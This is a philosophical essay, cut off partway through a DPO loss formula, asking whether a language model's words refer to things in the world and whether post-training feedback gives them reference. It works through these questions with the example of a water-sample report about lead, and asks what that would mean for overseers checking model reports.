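# Can post-training give a language model's words reference, and does that help anyone check its reports?

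## The question and the ideas it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text and then produce text of their own. Much of this output reads like reports about the world, but philosophers disagree about whether it really is about the world. Suppose a laboratory gives a model the instrument readings from a water sample, and the model produces the report "the sample contains lead". An overseer has to decide whether to act on that report. The overseer might want to know whether the word "lead" is about the metal or is only a string of letters that tends to follow strings like "the sample contains". The overseer would also want to know whether a report is easier to check if its words really are about things.

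Part of the dispute is about whether training connects a model's words to things in the world. Developers first train a model to predict text, and some philosophers think that prediction alone doesn't make this connection, or makes it only in limited domains. Developers then train the model further on feedback that rewards some answers over others. On the view examined here, this feedback supplies a link to the world that prediction did not.

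### Reference

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), reference is a relation between representations and objects or properties. The representations are chiefly words, but they can also be concepts, mental maps or pictures. For example, the name "Barack Obama" refers to a particular man. The usual metaphor is that some words "hook onto" things. Probably not all words do, but philosophers generally presume that proper names do, as do natural-kind terms such as "lead", which are words for naturally occurring kinds of substance or creature.

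A word can refer even when the sentence containing it is false. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) illustrate this in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* with a story about a picnic. Ants crawling through the sand happen to leave a trail in the shape of the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, a text message with the same sentence arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved this, not Giuseppe Peano. But Luke has still said something about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing about anybody. Similarly, if the water is clean, "the sample contains lead" is a mistake about lead, which it could not be unless "lead" referred.

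Reference is also separate from understanding. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that language models can produce words with reference, but decline to claim that the models understand language, know what they mean or have any conception of truth. Mandelkern and Linzen also distinguish whether a model's *words* refer from whether the *model* refers, as a speaker does by using a word. They address only the question about words.

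Reference does not guarantee reliability either. A chemist who is wrong about lead nine times out of ten is still talking about lead. Conversely, smoke is a reliable sign of fire, but it is not a statement about fire and cannot be mistaken. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the same example to explain why carrying information is not enough for representation, since every effect carries information about its cause. A representation must also be capable of being wrong. An overseer who learns that "lead" refers to lead therefore learns what would make the report true or false, but not how often such reports are true.

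### How history can fix what a word is about

Descriptivism, an older account of how a word comes to refer to one thing and not another, holds that a speaker has a description in mind and the name refers to whatever fits it. Kripke argued against this in *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, by pointing out how little most speakers can say to describe the people they name. The man in the street, asked about Richard Feynman, will say "he's a physicist or something". That description fits thousands of people, yet when the man uses the name, he still refers to Feynman.

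Kripke's alternative, known as the causal-historical account of reference, is that a name refers to a person because of the history that connects the speaker's use of the name to that person. Parents name a baby and talk about the child to their friends, other people meet the child, and the name spreads "from link to link as if by a chain". Someone at the far end of such a chain can refer to Feynman without remembering who first mentioned him, and without being able to tell him from another leading physicist, Murray Gell-Mann.

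Kripke adds that a historical connection passes on a name's reference only if the person who picks up the name intends to use it for the same thing as the people it came from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain. Speaks (2018), in *Kripke's alternative picture of reference*, notes that the theory thus has two parts, one about how a word first gets its reference and one about how later speakers keep it. The condition about intention belongs to the second part, and it could obviously cause trouble when the later speaker is a machine.

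The account extends from names to words for kinds of stuff. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical causal theories*, someone first fixes the reference of a kind word by perceiving or describing a sample, and others then borrow the word. The best-known argument comes from Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, exactly like Earth except that the liquid its inhabitants call "water" is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. The two liquids look and taste the same. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, an English speaker on Earth and a double on Twin Earth could share every belief and sensation about what they each called "water". Yet the Earth speaker's word would still refer to H₂O and the double's to XYZ. Since nothing in their minds differs, the difference in reference must come from the stuff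 that each community has been calling "water".

Putnam gives another version of the story using metals. Suppose Twin Earth makes its pots out of molybdenum and calls it "aluminum". Metallurgists could easily tell the two metals apart. Ordinary speakers can refer to the right one without being able to do this, because they share a language with the metallurgists. By the same reasoning, a person who has never seen lead and could not tell it from tin can still make a claim about lead. Whether a language model can inherit reference in this way, from the human uses of words in its training text, is contested.

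### The grounding problem

The doubt that a machine's words could refer to anything is older than language models. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. People can interpret the symbols, but then the meaning is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad gives the example of trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone, where every entry explains one unknown string with other unknown strings. This is very hard but possible for someone who already has a language, and codebreakers do something similar by drawing on their own language and their experience of the world. Harnad thinks it is impossible for someone learning a *first* language, and that a purely symbolic program is in that position. The symbol grounding problem is the problem of how symbols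 can get meaning from anything other than more symbols.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), brought the problem to language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well. Then A sends plans for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can only repeat a phrase B often used, "Cool idea, great job!" Later, a bear attacks A, who has a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon, but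 the octopus has no help to give. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus never learned meaning, and that its earlier messages made sense only because A interpreted them.

The story has proved a poor forecast of how well language models would perform. Bender and Koller put the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got back "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models give sensible advice about such things, so Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story with an octopus so good that the castaways may never notice the switch. But even this octopus has encountered only signals and their statistics, so the philosophical question remains whether any message it sends is about coconuts.

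Bender and Koller's argument is limited here in two ways. First, they define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and they argue that a system cannot learn this relation from the form of language alone. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that this leaves open whether the system's words refer, since Luke can refer to Peano despite having learned next to nothing about him. Second, the argument concerns only systems trained on predicting strings. Bender and Koller exempt training data that goes beyond form, and they grant that a learner able to recognize and interpret unit tests (small programs that check what other code does) would have "partial grounding". Post-training therefore falls largely outside their argument and has to be considered separately.

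"Grounding" has meanwhile become a word with several uses. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five of them. Applied to the word "lead", they come out as follows:

- *Referential* grounding connects the word to the thing in the world that it is about, the metal.
- *Sensorimotor* grounding connects it to stored perceptions and movements, such as the dull grey look of lead and its heft in the hand.
- *Relational* grounding connects it to other words: "metal", "heavy", "toxic".
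- *Communicative* grounding is what two people do when they settle in conversation that they are using "lead" in the same way, for instance to include lead compounds.
- *Epistemic* grounding connects the word to information in a knowledge base, say a table of legal limits for lead in drinking water.

The referential sense is the one at issue, because the other four connect one representation to another. A table of legal limits contains the word "lead", and somebody still has to explain what makes that entry about the metal. The same goes for the shared understanding of two speakers, which depends on what is in each speaker's head. (Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they license, but "lead" is not like that.)

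Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same complaint against Harnad's own solution, which was to build symbols up from sensory representations. The complaint is a little hasty, because Harnad's sensory representations are traces of the patterns that objects produce on the senses, so they already have a cause in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière would answer that the relation to the object then provides the grounding, and the sensory format is incidental. If they are right, giving the laboratory's model a camera or a database would not by itself settle what its word "lead" is about.

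### How developers train a model

*Pre-training* comes first and uses by far the most text. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe a typical collection of encyclopedias, academic articles, books, websites and computer code. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4's version splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The model then receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make that token more probable in that context. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. If a document runs "tests of the old pipes found high levels of" and continues with "lead", the procedure makes "lead"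 more probable there, whether or not the pipes contained lead.

Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training, and it usually starts with *instruction tuning*. A pre-trained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. To get it to answer, developers collect pairs of instructions and good responses and train the model to produce the response when given the instruction. One pair might consist of a set of instrument readings with the request "What does this sample contain?" and a chemist's written answer. The model learns to match a given text, as in pre-training, but now someone has chosen the text as an example of how to respond.

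In *preference tuning*, the model produces two answers to the same request, and a judge marks the better one by a standard such as helpfulness, harmlessness or factual accuracy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such judgments to train a separate reward model that predicts how people would rate an answer. They then adjust the language model to earn high predicted ratings, while keeping its behavior fairly close to what it was before. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and directly trains the language model to make preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière use preference tuning for factual accuracy to make their main case that post-training gives a model's internal states the function of tracking the world.

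With *verifiable rewards*, a program scores the model's answers. If the task is to write code, the program runs the code against unit tests; if the task is a mathematical proof, a proof checker verifies each line. The model receives a reward when the check succeeds, and training makes similar outputs more likely. For the water sample, the program could compare the model's answer with a laboratory result already on file. No one judges the answer at the moment of scoring, although someone chose the check and someone recorded the laboratory result. Here, "grader" means whatever scores the answers, whether a person, a reward model, another AI or a program.

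### Oversight and checkable reports

Oversight means finding out whether a model's outputs are right, and correcting the model or setting its output aside when they are not. It depends on checks, and some checks are better than others. If the overseer doubts the report about lead and asks the same model again, the model may well repeat its errors. A different model trained on much the same text could make the same error for the same reason. A chemist who rereads the instrument's printout will catch a misreading by the model, but not a badly calibrated instrument. A second laboratory that tests a fresh portion of the water with its own equipment can catch both.

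A *checkable report* is one whose truth an overseer can establish, with acceptable effort and expense, by a method that does not just repeat the model's own errors. Brett Reynolds's *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) similarly requires external checks to get their evidence from a source other than the process that produced the claim. Reynolds adds that the ability to correct errors is specific to each target. The overseer who sends the water to a second laboratory can check the model's claim about that sample, but the test does not help check other reports, such as one about the health of the people who drank the water.

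Whether an overseer can check a report depends on the overseer's situation as well as on the sentence. If the laboratory has poured the sample away and kept no record besides the model's report, the overseer may be unable to check "the sample contained lead", even if the word "lead" clearly refers to lead. Cost can also prevent checking, since a test that is cheap for one bottle may be too expensive to run on every tap in a city.

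The overseer's puzzle therefore contains three questions. First, does post-training give a model's words reference, or did they already have it from human text, or do they still lack it afterwards? Second, if post-training does give them reference, what do they refer to? Feedback that rewards reports of lead might tie the word to the metal or to whatever wins the grader's approval, and the two will often coincide. Third, if "lead" does refer to lead, does that help the overseer find out whether there is lead in the water?

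## What a model's words inherit from human text

People have used the word "lead" for the metal for centuries, and pre-training exposes a model to many of those uses. The model's word may refer to the metal simply because theirs did. If so, post-training did not give the word its reference. Several philosophers defend this idea of *inherited reference*, but they disagree about how the inheritance works. Their differences matter for judging a particular model, because some versions cover more words than others and some set conditions that a model could fail to meet.

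### Peano and natural history

Mandelkern and Linzen start from the premise that a word refers because of its natural history, their term for the causal-historical links that Kripke described. Their evidence is an example in which Luke sends a mistaken text message about Peano. The message repeats the only sentence he has read about Peano, so his only substantive belief about Peano is false. Yet his message is still about Peano, and would be even if he also wrongly assumed that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano". Luke's beliefs and abilities can't explain this, so the history of the name must explain it.

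Mandelkern and Linzen's next premise is that a model's inputs have histories of this kind, because the strings come from people who were using them to talk about things. This is their reply to the skeptic's objection that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that the form of a string doesn't determine what it is about. The model has no access to this history, but neither does Luke, who is mistaken about it.

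Suppose a model trained on Luke's one sentence produces the same sentence. For Mandelkern and Linzen, whether its "Peano" refers depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. They don't claim to settle this, so they conclude only that a model's words *may* refer. One argument for excluding models is that a member of the community must draw the usual inferences, for instance from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". They reject it because language models are good at learning connections between words.

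Their positive evidence that models are members of the community is mostly that chatbots talk like members, which doesn't show much. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, mention Codsworth, a robot assistant in the *Fallout* games whose voice comes from recordings of someone long dead. He sounds like a member too. The case that models inherit reference therefore has to rest on how they acquire their words.

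### Whether a model needs an intention

Kripke held that a speaker who picks up a name from others must intend to use it with the same reference. This condition is the obvious obstacle to saying that a model's words inherit their reference from human text, because it is doubtful that a model intends anything.

Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a thick reading of this requirement from a thin one. The thick reading, on which speakers intend a word to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, can't be right, because it would make Luke's "Peano" refer to Gödel. On the thin reading, speakers intend the word to refer to whatever its history in their community makes it refer to, which they can do without thinking about reference. Small children have such intentions, ants don't, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do.

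Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to get past the obstacle while assuming that models have no mental states. Koch first distinguishes using a familiar name from learning a new one. People mostly use familiar names automatically. Someone who says "Obama" in the middle of a conversation doesn't form a new intention to use the name as others do. It is enough that they haven't decided to use it differently. But when someone learns a name, something has to ensure that they carry on its existing use, and in people that intention does this.

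Koch argues that training can take the place of a speaker's intention to keep a name's reference. Pre-training adjusts a model until it uses words as they are used in its training texts, and a model without intentions can't decide that "Napoleon" would be a good name for an aardvark. Kripke added the intention requirement to exclude such cases, so Koch thinks Kripke could accept a machine whose design excludes them.

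Inheritance therefore depends on the training procedure. Koch acknowledges that a developer could train a system to depart from human usage, and that such a system would not continue the chain. If the argument works for names, it also works for words for kinds of stuff, such as "gold" and "lead", because Kripke thought people pass both along in the same way.

Gareth Evans's example of "Madagascar" shows that an unbroken chain isn't enough to preserve reference. The name originally referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied the name to the island, and Europeans followed him. Polo meant to use the name as his informants did, so by Kripke's condition it should still refer to the mainland, but it now refers to the island. The example doesn't prove that this intention is unnecessary, so it doesn't directly support the claim that a machine without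 the intention can refer. It does suggest that something else also helps determine what a name refers to.

Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information people associate with it. For "Madagascar", that source became the island after Marco Polo used the name for it. Koch adapts the proposal to models by treating statistics about the surrounding words as the information a model associates with a name. Those statistics come from human writers, whose own information comes from the island. By the same reasoning, a model's statistics for "lead" come from centuries of people using lead in plumbing, being poisoned by it and analysing it chemically. However, Evans was thinking of beliefs, and Koch concedes that if Evans's view requires them, a model's names don't refer under that view.

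Whether Kripke or Evans is right could matter for a model that is trained further. Suppose a laboratory spends months rewarding its model for writing "lead" whenever the instruments detect any heavy metal. On a simple version of Kripke's chain view, the word still refers to lead, and the model is now often wrong. On Evans's view, the word's reference could shift if the new source came to dominate, as happened with "Madagascar".

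### Words as public property

Koch looks for something in the machine that can play the role of an intention, whereas Jessica Pepp's talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* distinguishes two sources of meaning. "Subjectivist" meaning comes from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces the words. "Consumerist" meaning comes from the language itself, whatever its user believes or intends. Human speech has both kinds, but a language model's output has only the consumerist kind, and Pepp argues that people who call its meaning an illusion have looked only for the subjectivist kind. Pepp's *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) takes up the same theme, starting from Kripke's and Keith Donnellan's attacks on description theories.

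*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) gives two accounts of how a public language could do this. One comes from Evans's later work, which describes the use of a name as a practice with producers and consumers. Producers deal with the thing directly, can recognize it, and add to a common stock of information about it, which consumers draw on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we all use it successfully. For "lead", the chemists who run the tests are producers, and most of the public are consumers. Grindrod argues that a model is a consumer too, because it has plainly stored the information that goes with the words. Unlike a person, it is a consumer of *every* word it uses.

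Evans required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly because one name can belong to several people. "Lead" has a similar problem, since it is also a verb and the "lead" in a pencil is graphite. Grindrod drops the requirement of intention and suggests that other things, such as how the conversation continues, could settle which use applies. In a report on a water sample, there is little doubt that "lead" means the metal.

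Grindrod's other account comes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who treats words as conventions that survive because they are useful to both speakers and hearers. Declarative sentences survive because they tend to give hearers true beliefs. A use of a word gets its meaning by descending from earlier uses that were useful in this way, and the speaker doesn't need to have anything in mind at the time. Ants whose trail happens to form a word don't continue this line of descent, because the match is a coincidence. Grindrod thinks a language model does continue it, because pre-training makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to use the word where they did. A program that picks each word by looking only at the previous one is probably too simple to qualify.

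Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, propose a weaker condition for reference. They imagine a page of a Shakespeare biography blowing into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, because of its causal connection to what the biographer wrote. They call this *derivative* reference, as opposed to the *basic* reference of words that come directly from someone with beliefs, desires and intentions. A program that copies single words at random out of human texts also produces words with derivative reference, but it doesn't produce meaningful sentences. If it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the words are in that order only by chance.

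An overseer wants the whole report to mean something, so it matters how a new sentence can inherit meaning. Lederman and Mahowald first consider a program that takes a human sentence and swaps the names. Its output "Plato was born in 1564" may never have been written before, and it is false, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the grammar of the original. Grammar isn't enough in general, since some grammatical sentences mean nothing. They suggest that a modern model responds to what they call intelligibility, which a string has if someone could understand it by the conventions of the language. Very roughly, the model produces intelligible text because it learned from intelligible text, and would not have produced it otherwise. "The sample contains lead" can then be meaningful as a whole even if it is new.

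If Lederman and Mahowald are right about the random copier, a system needs to do very little for its single words to refer. An overseer who establishes that a model's "lead" refers to lead would then have learned almost nothing about the model, since a photocopier could pass the same test.

### Whether the history is enough

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that natural history can't explain reference even for people. History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to Putnam's XYZ, since XYZ played no part in the word's history. But it can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was present at every encounter with water, so the word traces back to both. Similarly, it can't explain why "lead" refers to lead and not to metal in general, because every sample of lead that anyone named was also a sample of metal.

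Ostertag considers whether experts could supply the missing difference, since ordinary speakers may defer to chemists. But even at work, chemists don't use "water" only in the presence of pure H₂O. A chemist who wants more warm water for a water bath means something less exact than one running an experiment sensitive to isotopes. To pick out the right uses, speakers would need the sort of beliefs and discriminating abilities that Mandelkern and Linzen wanted to do without.

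This shows that Mandelkern and Linzen's stated account of reference is incomplete, but it counts less against the idea of inheritance. Long before language models existed, human speakers somehow made "lead" refer to lead and not to metal in general, perhaps through what they had in mind when they introduced the word. Its reference doesn't have to be established again when a model borrows the word, any more than when a child does.

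Ostertag's other, stronger point is that, on Ostertag's reading of Kripke, each use of a name refers partly because the speaker intends to go on using it as others do, so a machine that joins the chain needs that intention too. Ostertag accepts that models' outputs could refer if models can have such intentions, or if deferring to other people's usage is inessential, but doubts that either is true. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* goes further and denies that deference could replace the missing intentions, though it allows that people can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what models write. Mitchell Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy "needlessly controversial" and prefers an approach inspired by the philosopher J. L. Austin. Koch has since replied in defense of the Kripkean approach.

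Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees with Koch that a chatbot's names can refer but denies that any chain connects them to the people in the training data. Wheeler objects that training uses internet posts as data about which words follow which, and never as statements about anybody. Someone could similarly count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what Kant said.

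Wheeler thinks the designers' intentions give a model's words reference instead. Suppose a father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank sends an automatic message to "SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but the name refers to only one of them because the people who set up the system gave it a purpose. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" can likewise state a truth because its makers designed it to. On this view, ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers. Human text still matters to Wheeler. If a perfect duplicate of ChatGPT came into existence by chance, its sentences would not be true.

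The comparison with counting is unfair to Koch. A count of "and" discards everything about Kant, whereas a pre-trained model can put Kant's name where a reader of Kant would. A photocopier doesn't treat sentences as statements either, but the words in its copies still refer. Wheeler also relies partly on ChatGPT's description of how it works, which is poor evidence because, according to its replies to Wheeler, ChatGPT was repeating public documentation and not looking inside itself.

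Someone who agrees with Wheeler that the designers' purposes give a model's words their reference has more reason than Koch to think that post-training contributes to that reference. Pre-training aims only at predicting text, and developers pursue true and relevant answers mostly in later stages, though Wheeler doesn't divide up the training in this way.

### Which words the argument covers

Baggio and Murphy object that Mandelkern and Linzen write about "words" in general but use only proper names and words for natural kinds as examples. They grant that the argument is valid for those words, though they reject the theory of reference behind it. They ask what "democracy" or "love" would trace back to, since neither goes back to an object that somebody once pointed at. They also ask what "here" and "us" refer to when a model uses them, since a model has no location and belongs to no group.

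Koch can answer part of this objection. Following other philosophers, Koch extends the argument to any word that people introduce with examples and then apply to anything of the same type. This covers "money" and "point guard" as well as "water", and perhaps some of Baggio and Murphy's abstract nouns. The extension doesn't cover "here" or "us", which refer to different things on different occasions.

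"The sample" in the laboratory's report is an expression of this sort. "Lead" is a word for a natural kind, but "the sample" could be any sample. The training text mentions countless samples, and the history of the word doesn't connect the report to the particular bottle on the bench. The laboratory has to make that connection by giving the model readings from the bottle and asking about them. So even if the inheritance argument succeeds, it covers "lead" but not "the sample". Koch allows that a chatbot could pick up a name from a user's message and inherit its reference, though only for that chat if the developer does not train on the messages. "The sample" presumably works in a similar way.

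Baggio and Murphy also object that a model's tokens needn't be things with a history. For example, one of GPT-4's tokens is "lessness", from "motionlessness", and it is hard to see what history that token would have. This objection seems weak, because movable type also breaks words into pieces, down to single letters, and the words in printed books still refer to things.

Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection is internalist. They hold that facts about a speaker's mind determine how words refer and that, strictly speaking, people rather than words do the referring. Luke's text message and the ants' trail give a reader the same marks, but the reader's mind treats them differently. Models, they argue, lack the mental structures that connect language with the world, so neither models nor their words refer. They ask whether anything would follow about reference if someone trained a fluent model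 entirely on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences. They think the answer is obvious, presumably no. But Mandelkern and Linzen would give the same answer, since nobody used those trails to talk about anything.

Baggio and Murphy want readers to be able to identify errors in a machine-written biography of Peano even if the name "Peano" in it refers to nobody. They suggest that a model's text can be *about* Peano, or about electrons, without any of its words referring, in the sense that it has the same subject matter as it would if a person had written it. For an overseer, this works much like inherited reference. On either view, the laboratory's report is about lead, and it is false if there is no lead in the water.

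A more radical option is to do without reference. Lederman and Mahowald summarize Piantadosi and Hill (2022) as holding that meanings consist in the relations between concepts, and that because models clearly capture many of these relations, their words can be meaningful without any perceptual contact with things. On this view, "lead" gets its meaning from its relations to concepts like "metal", "heavy" and "toxic". This may be a good account of one kind of meaning, but it doesn't determine what would make a report true. Ordinary speakers on Putnam's Twin Earth could connect "aluminum" with all the same concepts as we do, yet use it for molybdenum. An overseer deciding what to test the water for needs to know which metal the word refers to.

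### Names a model makes up

A model can inherit a word's reference only if someone has already used the word to refer. Lederman and Mahowald point out that models can also invent names for new things, and no human text uses those names for them. They call this the *novel reference problem*. Suppose the laboratory's model analyzes readings from fifty samples, detects the same unidentified substance in twelve of them, and calls it "Residue Q". "Residue Q was present in March" looks like a claim about a particular substance. If it is one, earlier uses of "Residue Q" can't explain why, because there were none.

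Lederman and Mahowald raise this as a problem for the view that models are cultural technologies like libraries, which pass on what people have already said and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own. If models did have such attitudes, they could name things as people do, and the problem would disappear. Lederman and Mahowald note that *interpretationism* makes it easier to accept that models have them. On this theory, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behavior well, so it needn't be conscious, or even intelligent. Whether interpretationism is the right theory of belief is a much larger dispute.

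A more modest solution may work in some cases. Koch thinks a model could introduce a name by describing what it stands for, and its users could then adopt the name. If the model writes that "Residue Q" stands for whatever caused the unexplained readings, the explanation uses only existing words, and the new name can take its reference from them. In an earlier draft, Lederman and Mahowald argued that answers to the problem would complicate the library view so much that it would lose its appeal. The added complexity is a problem for someone defending the library view, but not for an overseer, who can check whether the model or its users have explained the new term. If nobody has, inheritance gives no reason to think the term refers to anything.

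### What this leaves for post-training

If any of these versions of inheritance is right for words like "lead", the word in the model's report already refers to the metal when pre-training ends, so feedback did not give it its reference. If the skeptics are right that each use requires an intention, the word does not yet refer at that stage, and post-training would have to supply an intention or an adequate substitute.

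Even if a model's words inherit reference from human text, that reference has little to do with what goes on inside the model. Two models could have exactly the same parameters, with one trained on text from Earth and the other on identical text from Twin Earth. On the inheritance view, "water" refers to H₂O in the first model's output and to XYZ in the second's. Nobody could discover this difference by examining the parameters. The words refer as they do because of where they came from, and this doesn't require any internal state of the model to represent water.

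Grindrod thinks a model's outputs are meaningful, but doubts that learning to predict words gives its internal states the kind of function that would make them about the world. A model could learn to predict an elaborate artificial language in which no word stood for anything. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that words can inherit reference but observes that a historical chain doesn't explain how a model uses what it inherited. A model can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, and some organization among its vectors must make this possible. So a defender of post-training can grant that the word "lead" already referred to the metal, and still maintain that feedback, not pre-training, connects the model's internal states to it.

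## The argument that post-training adds a link to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière make the most developed case that post-training adds a link to the world. When the laboratory's model processes the instrument readings and writes "the sample contains lead", some pattern of activity in the network makes it write "lead" and not "tin". They argue that training on feedback can make such a pattern represent the metal, and that the word then refers to the metal because the pattern helped to produce it. They call this meaning *intrinsic* because it doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the model. Their argument relies on a theory of functions that philosophers developed mainly for biology.

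### Functions that come from selection

On the *selected-effects* theory, a thing's function is the past effect that explains why things of that kind persisted. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. Hearts persisted because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, and the noise did not help.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* credits Larry Wright with the first developed defense of this idea by a philosopher, in the 1970s. Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. This definition covers too much. If a man grips a live electric pole and the current prevents him from letting go, his grip lets the current through and persists because it does so, but that isn't the grip's function. Millikan and Karen Neander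 avoided such cases by requiring that the effect led natural selection, or some similar process, to favor things of that kind.

A thing can have a function it fails to perform, as when a diseased pineal gland secretes no melatonin. Teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain representation by functions, uses this to explain error. Suppose someone glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. If their mental state has the function of responding to cats, it is mistaken, because paper triggered it. If the state instead represented whatever caused it, it would represent cats or crumpled paper, and the person would have made no mistake.

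In a compact version of the theory, AI safety researcher Abram Demski says that a symbol means whatever optimization has shaped it to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a city and the city isn't about the map, even though each carries as much information about the other. The mapmaker changes the map to fit the city, not the other way around. Training likewise changes the model's answers to fit the water.

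Processes other than evolution might also confer functions. David Papineau appealed to learning, and Fred Dretske to conditioning, in which an animal comes to rely on an inner state because it indicates something useful. But philosophers don't agree on which processes qualify. Functions can also change. Penguins' flippers evolved from forelimbs that were for flying but are no longer for that, so some versions of the theory count only recent selection. On those versions, a pattern that arose in pre-training could get a new function if a later stage of training kept it for a different reason.

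### The argument in steps

With this theory in place, Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument runs as follows:

1. An internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of carrying it.
2. A model trained on human text has states that carry information about the world, because the world affected what people wrote.
3. A state gets the function of carrying some information if training keeps the state because it carries that information.
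4. Next-token prediction sets a standard of success within language, since all that counts is whether the model predicted the token that came next.
5. Preference tuning for factual accuracy sets a standard outside language, since the accuracy of an answer depends on how things are.
6. Such tuning therefore keeps some states because they carry information about the world. Those states represent the world, and they misrepresent it when they go wrong.
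7. When those states help to produce an answer, the answer is about the world too.

Coelho Mollo and Millière regard the second step as easy. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it, because what they have heard and read traces back to people who have. A model's information about lead is indirect in the same way. Rhee traces the chain further, from things to human practice, then to language, training data, parameters and the states that produce an output, and concludes that human practice remains the source of whatever grounding the model has. Coelho Mollo and Millière could agree that the information comes from human practice, but they think information isn't enough without a function.

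The third step is more open to dispute. Natural selection works on a population of rival organisms, whereas training repeatedly adjusts one set of parameters. Coelho Mollo and Millière still call training a form of selection because it stabilizes some internal states and not others. Someone who accepts that conditioning gives functions to states in an animal's brain has little reason to deny that training can do the same in a network. But someone who thinks that only natural selection confers functions will reject this step, whatever the facts about language models.

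The fourth and fifth steps depend on a distinction between a model's *proximate* function and an *ultimate* function. The proximate function is next-token prediction. An ultimate function is a broader aim that the model serves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world correctly. Preference tuning changes which answers count as successes, but it doesn't change the proximate function, because the model still produces its answer one token at a time.

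Preference tuning usually relies on people to judge those successes, which may make the argument circular. The Encyclopedia points out that a theory of how meaning first arises can't appeal to selection by creatures whose thoughts already have meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière avoid this problem because they don't claim that meaning first arises in language models. They claim only that once a state has acquired its function, it represents lead whether or not anybody interprets it, just as a child's concept of uranium is the child's own even though the child needed teachers to acquire it.

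In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 Brains Blog post about their argument, a reader named Wojciech Kryszak asks how a model differs from a PID controller, the sort of simple device that keeps an oven at a set temperature. People tune both to behave successfully and judge whether they do. The comparison is fair, and the theory may well imply that some controllers have very simple representations. This is less of a problem than it sounds, since Coelho Mollo and Millière already think that quite simple organisms have states with intrinsic meaning, but it does mean that a system needn't be sophisticated to have such states.

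The seventh step needs more support, because a word does not get its reference just from being caused by a state that has one. A state that represents lead could also help produce the word "toxic" or the sentence "please test again", and neither refers to lead. Presumably "lead" in the report refers to lead partly because it does in English, so the inheritance described earlier still plays a part. The argument better supports a more modest conclusion, that the model's report is produced partly by an internal state that is itself about the metal.

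### One comparison, worked through

Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the fifth and sixth steps with a simple case. A model has been through pre-training and instruction tuning. Judges then compare pairs of its answers, and consider only which answer contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Developers use the judgments to tune the model by DPO. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe this in words, but the formula shows more exactly where the world comes in. For a single comparison, DPO adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

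$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is the request, here the instrument readings followed by "What does this sample contain?"
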